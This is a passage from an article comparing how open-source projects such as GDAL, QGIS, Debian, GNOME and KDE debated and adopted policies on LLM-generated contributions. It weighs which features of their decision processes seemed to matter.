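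Dawson took as hisаmodel GDAL, a library that reads and converts map data. Its policy allows limited use of LLMs but requires a human to be the main author of each contribution. *RFC 111* records that nine members of GDAL's steering committee voted for the policy. A committee can decide quickly, but it works only if contributors accept its authority, and KDE has no such committee covering all its programs.

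The QGIS discussion stayed practical. One participant, Greg Troxel, argued that the rule should cover LLM-generated text that reaches the project, but not what people ask a chatbot before they submit their own work. It is unclear whether QGIS has since adopted Dawson's June proposal. The visible drawback was a few months of discussion, during which the old policy stayed in force and maintainers could still cite it.

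### Which features of process seem to matter

Unlike GNOME and KDE contributors, Debian's developers knew beforehand who could vote and when the debate would end. People who lost could dislike the result without disputing the process. In GNOME, Bassi and Day disagreed about whom the proposer had to consult, and in KDE it wasn't even clear who could adopt the draft.

Debian's competing proposals probably helped too, because critics could write an alternative instead of trying to stop the only proposal. KDE could easily do the same by publishing two or three versions, leaving them up for a month and letting contributors of every kind rank them in private. It could also survey users at the same time.

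But these few cases are weak evidence that such a process would work, partly because the proposals differed. Debian's voters chose a permissive text under which almost nobody had to change how they worked, whereas Bassi's proposal would have restricted people by default. Debian might have lost volunteers too if the ban had won, and GNOME might have kept Bassi if he had proposed something milder. Nobody has counted how many people left these projects over AI, and projects that settled the question without a public fight are less likely to appear in the news.
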